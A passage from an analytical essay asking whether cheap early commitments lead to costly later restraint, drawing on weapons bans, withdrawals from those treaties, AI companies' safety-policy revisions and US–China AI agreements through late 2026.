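| Decision adopted | An instrument whose legal status is undecided | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

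Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal's wording weakened. At the start of the week, a clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday, diplomats were discussing a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight this became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the text still said "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone. Russia's chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept negotiations of any kind.

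The meetings were closed, and Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The final document names no objectors, but the conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had rejected "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that the talks ended just before five on the morning of Saturday 21 November.

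The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but none has promised to adopt it. The expert group must try to write a document that explains how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how armies can put those laws into practice. It must also consider whether the law needs further development. Its first session starts on 1 March 2027. In 2028 it will report to the members and recommend what legal form the document should take, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. Any one country can block the document, the recommendation or the protocol.

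The decision goes a little further than earlier ones. The experts' 2021 instructions already included the word "elaborate", but they were then working on possible measures. They later moved on to elements, and now to a whole instrument. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, welcomed it but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty (ABC News 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

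### The veto and the value of the weapons

The consensus rule let some members block the treaty talks that the majority wanted, but it doesn't explain why they did so, since the same rule had allowed the laser ban in 1995. A few major powers were developing lasers then too, but they decided they could do without using them to blind people.

The opponents' votes in New York suggest that they object to the substance. The General Assembly decides by majority, so the United States and Russia could not block the resolution, but they voted no anyway. ABC News reports that both are among the countries furthest ahead with AI weapons and want more freedom to develop them. The American request for a document that is easy to revise also fits Canfil's finding that states keep their options open while they are still adopting a technology. Campaigners say armies have used drones that can strike on their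 own in only a few cases, so the drones' full value is still unknown.

Bad relations between the powers may have contributed. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the members never adopted one or agreed on rules of procedure. Such a conference might have failed to ban even a useless weapon. But the convention also had trouble with valuable weapons in calmer times. According to a United Nations record, Austria regretted at the 2006 review conference that five years of work on mines other than anti-personnel mines had produced no protocol. These other mines are mostly anti-vehicle mines, which armies value for stopping tanks.

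In 2011 the consensus rule, which can block strong agreements, also blocked a weak one. The United States, Russia, China and other owners of large stockpiles were willing to accept a protocol that banned older cluster munitions and allowed newer ones. Some fifty countries refused. Most of them had already joined a full ban and thought a weaker agreement would make the remaining weapons look legitimate.

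The most likely reason that talks on an autonomous weapons treaty did not start in 2026 is that a few powerful states valued the weapons and the consensus rule let them block everyone else. With majority voting, the other members could have started talks, but the United States and Russia would probably have stayed out of the treaty.

The earlier bans gave supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons a forum, a legal form and a respected example. Supporters asked for a new protocol just like the one on lasers. None of this made the United States or Russia more willing to accept limits. It may even have slowed the majority down by giving it a reason to spend thirteen years in a forum where it could not win. Løvold concludes that countries serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere, as others did with landmines.

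### The path outside the convention

In May 1996 the convention's members tightened their rules on landmines but didn't ban them. That October, Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, invited any willing government to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines by the end of the next year. Negotiators finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States pulled out after failing to get an exception for Korea and other changes. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty.

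Norway repeated the method ten years later for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The convention's 2006 review conference had failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited willing governments to start their own talks. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 of them adopted a treaty. The third ban, on nuclear weapons, followed a series of conferences on what the weapons do to people. In July 2017, 122 countries voted at the United Nations for a treaty that prohibits them completely.

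Activists moved from one campaign to the next. Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the landmine campaign, helped launch Stop Killer Robots in 2013. Beatrice Fihn led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the same prize in 2017, and later founded Lex International. The groups still work as one community. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026), a round-up, covers talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, a meeting on cluster munitions in Laos and general arms debates in New York.

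The campaigns also reused methods. Each described a weapon by its effects on civilians, brought survivors to meet diplomats, and worked with a core group of small and middle-sized countries willing to proceed without the great powers.

The treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons clearly share legal text. All three open with a promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, and all three require help for victims. Under the landmine and cluster munition treaties, a country at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends. The nuclear treaty has a similar rule and combines it with the "extraordinary events" clause from the 1963 test ban treaty.

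This sequence clearly passes the first two parts of the test for carry-over, because the easier bans came first and later negotiators used them. But joining did not require a steadily larger sacrifice. Landmines were useful, but many soldiers thought armies could manage without them. In 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the Gulf War coalition, told President Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible.

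Some members gave up more when they banned cluster munitions. British forces had used them in Iraq in 2003, and the Ministry of Defence wanted to keep two types. Gordon Brown, the prime minister, overruled the ministry during the Dublin talks. This is the best example in this history of an earlier ban contributing to a later sacrifice, because the campaign and the treaty text that Britain faced both drew on the landmine ban. But the sacrifice was modest, since Britain still had other artillery and bombs.

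The nuclear treaty covers the most powerful weapons, yet its members had none to give up. Every nuclear-armed state boycotted the talks, as did all the members of NATO except the Netherlands, which cast the only vote against the treaty. As the banned weapons became more valuable, the states that relied on them stayed out, so those that joined still gave up fairly little. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have not joined any of the three treaties.

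Supporters reply that a stigma also affects states outside a treaty, as the stigma on gas did. This is partly right. After 1991 the United States almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines, and for years it exported none. But its restraint lasted while it had little need of mines or cluster munitions. When the war in Ukraine made both useful again, the United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in July 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines in November 2024.

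### The withdrawals since 2025

The same war also put pressure on countries that had signed the treaties. Lithuania became the first to leave the cluster munitions treaty, and five European members have left the landmine treaty.

| Country | Treaty | Gave notice | Left | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 | Russia uses these weapons, and Lithuania needs every effective means of defence |
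| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | A greater military threat from Russia and Belarus |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | A long border with Russia, which has never joined |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Defence of its eastern border |

Ukraine told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the landmine treaty, arguing that Russia had an unfair advantage because it used mines. Other members dispute the suspension because the treaty has no provision for it and does not let a country leave during a war.

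Finland stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997 because its army wanted mines to defend the border, and joined only in 2012, after years of planning for substitutes. By the end of 2015 it had destroyed about a million mines. Finland had always considered mines useful, but its government was willing to give them up when an invasion seemed unlikely. It decided to leave the treaty after thirteen years as a member. The change in the threat mattered more to that decision than the years of compliance or any taboo that had developed around mines.

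This supports the sceptics, who expect compliance to last only while temptation is low. But the taboo did not vanish. The countries that left followed the legal procedure for withdrawing, promised to keep obeying the laws of war and defended their decision as a painful necessity. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay. So did most of the treaty's 160 or so members, but few of them are likely to be invaded, so their decision to stay is weaker evidence than Norway's.

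Leaving the mine ban treaty also takes time and money. Finland destroyed mines under the treaty and, like Lithuania, has had to plan new production. A country that gives up a weapon can therefore take longer to rearm even after it has changed its mind, which may make officials more reluctant to destroy other stockpiles.

### Cooper's objection

Cooper's criticism would apply even if nobody had left. Cooper thinks the bans on landmines and cluster munitions suited Western governments, which were presenting their wars as humane and precise, while the usual history treats the bans as victories of ordinary people over military interests. A campaign against crude weapons that kill civilians for years after a battle implied that armies with guided bombs were fighting responsibly. On this view, banning a cheap weapon makes expensive ones more respectable, which most benefits the countries that can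 afford them.

The text of the cluster treaty gives this argument some support, because it bans cheap, indiscriminate weapons but exempts costly ones that use an early form of autonomous targeting. A weapon is exempt if it carries fewer than ten small bombs and each bomb weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic systems to destroy or disable itself if it fails. Only advanced arms industries can make such weapons. German and Franco-Swedish artillery shells meet the conditions. Their bombs search the ground for a vehicle and fire when their sensors find one.

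There are good reasons to doubt the broader claim. Guided bombs had already proved effective in the Gulf War of 1991, a year before the landmine campaign began, and armies would have bought them in any case. The exemption also had a humanitarian purpose, because bombs that disable themselves leave less danger behind. Campaigners sought limits on expensive weapons too. Many of the same groups worked for the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which covers tanks, warships and combat aircraft. Others pressed for the 2022 declaration on the use of explosive weapons in towns, which applies to both guided and crude bombs and was endorsed by more than eighty countries, including the United States. These agreements are much weaker than the bans, because the treaty mainly requires governments to assess the risks before they export arms, and the declaration is not binding.

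Cooper is therefore more convincing about how governments justify the weapons they keep than about why they have them. The talks on autonomous weapons could also help governments justify what they keep. In its November paper, the United States argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly. Under a narrow ban on machines that nobody can predict or control, governments would give up weapons that few commanders want, and would find it easier to present all the others as responsible.

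## The record of AI companies' safety promises

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have promised in writing to hold back any model they cannot make safe. No model at the time posed the dangers they had in mind, so they gave up little by promising. Models have since improved enough for some of the promises to take effect, and the companies have had to decide whether to keep them when that means a larger sacrifice. This makes their record a useful test of whether giving up something of little value makes it easier to give up something valuable later.

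### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI safety levels, named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model that could substantially help someone commit mass murder, for example, would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it lacked the safeguards for the next level. Scaling meant making its models more capable.

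The promise did not change the products Anthropic was selling. But the company expected the next level to become a difficult constraint within a year or two, and said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building AI that threatened the world. But it wrote that competitors' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

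It has since revised the policy eight times.

| Version | Date | Effect on the duty to pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Anthropic must pause training or delay release if it lacks the safeguards for a model's level |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | It may use quicker substitute safeguards, and must pause training only if it lacks the required security |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | The duty stays, but Anthropic no longer has to define each new level in advance |
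| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | The duty stays, but the required security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | The duty to pause whatever rivals do disappears, and any duty to delay depends on competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | No new duty, but Anthropic makes clear that it may pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | No change, though a trust that oversees the company gains power over outside reviews |
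| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | No change, though the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons does change |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | No change in wording, but a narrower definition of the AI progress that triggers the strictest rules |

Anthropic predicted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it would rarely need its stronger restrictions, such as withdrawing or deleting a model. A year earlier it had ruled out competition as an excuse, but it now said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

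Anthropic first had to act on its promise in May 2025, when it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make biological or chemical weapons. It applied the next level of safeguards and released the model without a pause. The safeguards did require resources. Anthropic had expected the security standard to occupy 5 to 10 per cent of its staff, and early in 2025 its researchers estimated that filters to block dangerous answers added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to run a model.

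Eight days before the release, Anthropic exempted itself from guarding against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. The argument is plausible, but the company dropped the requirement just before it had to meet it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version with this change, still committed the company not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

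Nine months later Anthropic gave up that commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had met the earlier standard at reasonable cost but might find the higher ones impossible to meet alone. For example, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had judged that no company could yet protect its models from the most capable state hackers. Test results had also been ambiguous, so Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had been slow to act. The company said it could have kept the promise by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose. Instead, it rewrote the policy before reaching those levels.

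Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. So it kept the promise while compliance was easy and withdrew it as the difficult stage approached, much as Downs and colleagues would have predicted. Outside analysts also read the old policy as a real commitment, and Williams and Freund describe it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a commitment to pause.

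### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a company that stops alone may leave the world no safer, because careless developers who continue would set the pace. In June 2026 the company called for a verifiable pause that several leading laboratories would observe together. It conceded that a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

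The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, similarly argues that a company that is ahead can use its lead to do safety work, but only for as long as the lead lasts. In his example, two countries are racing to build an AI far more capable than people. The chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country rushes and wins, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. You have reason to rush if the rival is rushing, but you may well prefer to hold back if the rival holds back, so the race need not be a prisoner's dilemma.

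Under those assumptions, it makes sense for a company's promise to depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

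Neither commitment applies when a single careless rival is close behind, which is when a race is most dangerous. Both also require Anthropic to know a lot about other companies' secret work, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either commitment applies. Arms negotiators have inspectors and satellites to gather such information, but the companies' earlier promises gave them no way to inspect one another.

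### The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026

The strictest part of Anthropic's current policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. One way to reach the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress, so that the company makes two years' progress in one. If progress normally multiplied the effective scale of a model by 9 in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold would not apply if other factors slowed research enough to offset the speedup from AI tools and keep overall progress steady.

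On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, nine days before it celebrated its stock market debut, it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this second statement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The two statements can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

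Under the 2024 wording, Anthropic expected that AI able to dramatically accelerate research would need protection against theft by states, and it would have had to pause training if it lacked the required security. Under the 2026 wording, it has to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish the results, but it no longer has to pause training.

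Anthropic did slow down, however. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model follows instructions and human values. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one, though Anthropic itself will try only 14 days.

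Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. The delay may have hurt Anthropic less than it seems, since the company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought six weeks unimportant, or valued a reputation for caution more than the lost time. Critics were less impressed by the company's overall record. Earlier in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory, and on the day of the company's market debut more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against the use of AI to build better AI.

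The delay is consistent with both sides of the dispute about carry-over. Anthropic used a threshold and a reporting system that it might never have built without the 2023 promise. But it had dropped the duty to pause by the time it reached the threshold, and it chose the length of the delay itself.

### OpenAI and the Seoul commitments

Other companies soon copied Anthropic's approach. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, which rated models from low to critical risk in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI promised to release only models that rated medium or below once safeguards were in place, and to stop developing any that remained critical. This promise also required little sacrifice when it was made, because OpenAI did not treat a model as highly capable in any of these areas until nineteen months later.

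In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company Zhipu, made a joint promise at an AI summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies set their own thresholds, and nobody could penalise them for breaking the promise.

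The companies' first deadline was for publishing their frameworks, which they had promised to do by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Some missed it. By that March, METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, had counted twelve published policies, fewer than the number of companies that had signed. Elon Musk's xAI had released only a draft.

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause narrower than its critics sometimes suggest, but OpenAI would judge for itself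 whether it had met them.

That July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and for the first time treated a model as highly capable in biology. It had no firm proof that the model could help a beginner do severe harm, but it added filters, monitoring and other safeguards as a precaution. It did not use the clause about rivals. Like Anthropic two months earlier, OpenAI kept its promise by adding protections to a product it could still sell, so neither company had to give up a model it had built.

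If every company's safety promises let it relax its safeguards when a rival does, a single reckless release could justify several others. If the companies had also agreed to match each other's better safeguards, their promises could have pushed standards up. Anthropic's current policy commits it to try to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at comparable cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

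### Restraint that cost something

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its duty to pause, it refused to give up two other limits and suffered serious consequences. Its terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. These limits did the company little harm at first, because the Pentagon accepted them when it awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

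Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Amodei refused the day before the deadline. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but he thought current AI was too unreliable for them. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which restricted military contractors' use of Claude. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, but it accepted the language about lawful purposes.

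In March Anthropic told a court that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). That ruling still stood in mid-November, and Anthropic had not dropped the limits.

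Anthropic's refusal to allow certain uses of its models is the clearest case of a company keeping a restraint after it became expensive. Anthropic lost a customer and risked losing others, but it could keep improving its models and selling them elsewhere. A long pause would have put its place among the leading developers at risk. This difference may explain why, in the same week, it kept its promise to restrict uses and loosened its promise to pause.

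Moonshot, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, gave up some capability in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Filters offer little protection once people can run a model on their own computers, so removing dangerous knowledge beforehand makes more sense for Moonshot than for Anthropic or OpenAI. Users could still try to train some of it back in.

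The sacrifice was real but small, since the new model was still far better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33 per cent. In early December the new model led the models that anyone can download on a general index of ability, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot did not sign the promise made in Seoul, so that promise does not directly explain its choice. It could have been following its competitors' example, responding to pressure from governments or protecting its reputation.

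### Whether the promises caused the conduct

Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 are the best evidence that a promise that required little when it was made changed what a company did later. Anthropic had written the requirement more than a year and a half earlier, and says it developed better filters to comply. It might have built some filters anyway, since it would face lawsuits and public anger if its product helped cause an attack. But the policy gave its engineers a specific task and made the release of a valuable model depend on finishing it.

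Promises can also leave a company with tests and staff that outlast them. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it reached this goal in October, almost three months early, using an automated system. The goal came with the policy that removed the duty to pause development, so a company can keep building safety tools while promising less about when it will pause.

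*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how such practices might spread between companies. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, Amodei says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This would be a form of carry-over, because a rival that copied the practice to hire people would later have staff who expected it to continue. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but points out that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards more powerful AI while also encouraging them to be careful.

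The Pentagon dispute is harder to trace to an earlier promise. The limits were already in place, so Amodei had to defend them or abandon them openly, and many employees had by then joined a company known for its caution, which would also have made it harder to give in. But the limits were separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Amodei may have refused simply because he thought the uses were wrong or the technology wasn't ready. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered without internal records from the negotiations.

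Most of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes has, but says that at other times it has not, and that outside pressure has sometimes forced its decisions in ways that are hard to see. Outside review helps a little. METR saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and thought the public version understated how much progress had accelerated. Judging by the private figures, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling that would meet the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not yet reached it.

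Only Anthropic's safety policy has a version history long and detailed enough to compare an early promise with the company's conduct at several later stages. Three years of one company's record can't show what a typical company would do, especially as Anthropic's founders set out to be unusually careful. But if even Anthropic dropped its duty to pause, less cautious companies seem unlikely to keep a similar one under the same pressure.

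### Promises and the law

Anthropic counts the policy's influence on law among its successes. California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, much as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already done voluntarily. Legislators could copy a working document, and companies that already had one lost little by accepting the requirement. The legal form carried over, as it did from the landmine treaty to the cluster munitions treaty.

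Others fear that voluntary promises delay stricter laws by making companies look as if they are already regulating themselves. The companies' lobbying partly supports this view. In August 2024, three months after signing in Seoul, OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. In March 2025 it asked the federal government for a voluntary partnership that would also shield companies from state laws. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a later OpenAI report that says democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules.

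It is hard to show that the promises caused the delay. The governor vetoed the 2024 bill, but many companies and politicians had opposed it for other reasons, including fear of driving the industry away. Anthropic blames the slow progress in Washington on a political shift towards competition and growth. Nobody has tested whether AI companies' promises weaken support for strict laws, as the mild climate measure weakened support for a carbon tax. Amodei now wants a law that requires independent tests and limits how fast companies can use AI to improve AI, so Anthropic's promises have not stopped it from asking for stricter rules.

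The laws so far have mostly adopted the less demanding part of the promises. California's 2025 act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but largely leaves them to decide when they would hold back a model. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the act by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. A company that wants to avoid such disputes can promise less, because the act allows it to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days.

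## US–China agreements on AI and the dispute over what easy cases teach

A company that fears being overtaken is more willing to hold back if its rivals must hold back too, and only governments can compel them. The leading AI companies are mostly American or Chinese, so a general limit would need both governments' agreement. Between November 2024 and November 2026, their leaders agreed on three small measures on AI, none of which stopped anyone from building or selling anything. Supporters hope that such measures will lead to larger ones. Sceptics think AI is so valuable that easy agreements don't show whether hard ones are possible.

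### Three steps in two years

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's name for AI, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for incidents | The same dialogue and channel, and a statement that AI must stay under human control |
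| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No major military operation without a human involved | AI must always remain under human control |

In their Lima statement, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither side gave up anything it is known to have wanted. The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a person involved in every such decision, and the Chinese Communist Party, which guards its control of the army, has little reason to let software fire its missiles.

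Outsiders cannot check the promise, because satellite photographs of a missile silo don't show whether a person or a program would give the order to launch, and either country could change its program overnight. The statement also left out the systems that warn of an attack and recommend a response. The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, warns that adding AI to two nuclear powers' decision-making creates new dangers even if neither lets a machine decide to launch.

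American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first government talks on AI, but no second round followed. Trump and Xi discussed guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI during trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The dialogue was the first under the trade mechanism, but the ministry's description suggests that little of the Geneva talks had survived a change of American president. The wording on human control agreed in Lima lasted better, and Lonergan notes that China's account of the September summit echoes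 it.

After the summit, the two governments published almost identical sentences about the dialogue and the incident channel, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither government gave up a technology or a use of one. Outsiders can see whether officials meet, but not whether a government has left an incident unreported. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

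It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month, and no public announcement had appeared by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said that conversation would advance the dialogue.

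Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in a television interview on 20 November, the day after the leaders met. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) records three versions of it: humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

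The first version would forbid a drone from choosing its own target, while the third would let a commander order an attack and leave every later choice to machines. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call to keep AI under human control but does not mention military operations.

The American government almost certainly meant something close to the third version, because its diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding limits on autonomous weapons that same week. On that reading, the two countries gave up very little, since military commanders don't want a computer to start a war. Nobody could check whether the countries kept the promise, for the same reasons as in Lima.

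The Shenzhen understanding extends the promise from nuclear weapons to other large operations, so some of the language carried over. But the promise required little sacrifice in either area. Matthijs Maas had already questioned the value of such promises in a 2019 article on what nuclear history teaches about military AI. He argued that complex systems will keep having accidents that their operators cannot foresee or stop in time, so an assurance of human control is largely inadequate.

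### The restraint both governments refused

Before the September summit, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for the United States to work with China to slow AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that a safety deal could win Trump and Xi the Nobel Peace Prize. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that both governments rejected a slowdown on 14 September. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. The Chinese foreign ministry called the American debate fear-mongering, and some people in China saw the proposed slowdown as a way for the United States to keep its lead.

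Worries about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, according to Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as saying on the morning of 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

Within two weeks, the same two governments accepted a measure that required almost nothing of them and refused one that would have required a great deal. This is what Downs and colleagues would expect. It is weak evidence against carry-over, though, because there was no time for the new dialogue to change anyone's mind.

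It is also poor evidence of crowding out. Both governments had refused the slowdown six days before Bessent proposed the alert system, so the proposal did not displace the slowdown. The system could still reduce pressure for a slowdown later if the public comes to think a hotline has made AI safe, as the mild climate measure did in the carbon tax experiments.

The United States has meanwhile tried to limit Chinese AI without China's consent by controlling exports of advanced chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent kept these controls out of his September proposal. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including for chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with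 the competition over AI, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

McDonnell recommends keeping the subjects apart because this protects a small agreement from a larger dispute. But it also means that a country that hides an AI incident faces no penalty in other areas. The export controls may also make a later limit harder to negotiate, since they give China a reason to see any American proposal for restraint as another attempt to hold it back.

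The separation isn't complete either, because the AI dialogue began inside the trade talks. In September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months and were due to discuss its future at a summit in Miami in mid-December. A breakdown over tariffs could therefore end the AI talks too. China has halted talks over unrelated disputes before. In August 2022 it cancelled several sets of military talks and suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

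### What a habit of talking could lead to

Lonergan argues that the September measures are not arms control, because they do not restrain AI development, change the balance of power, or include any means of enforcement or verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which may reduce the risk of accidental war. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

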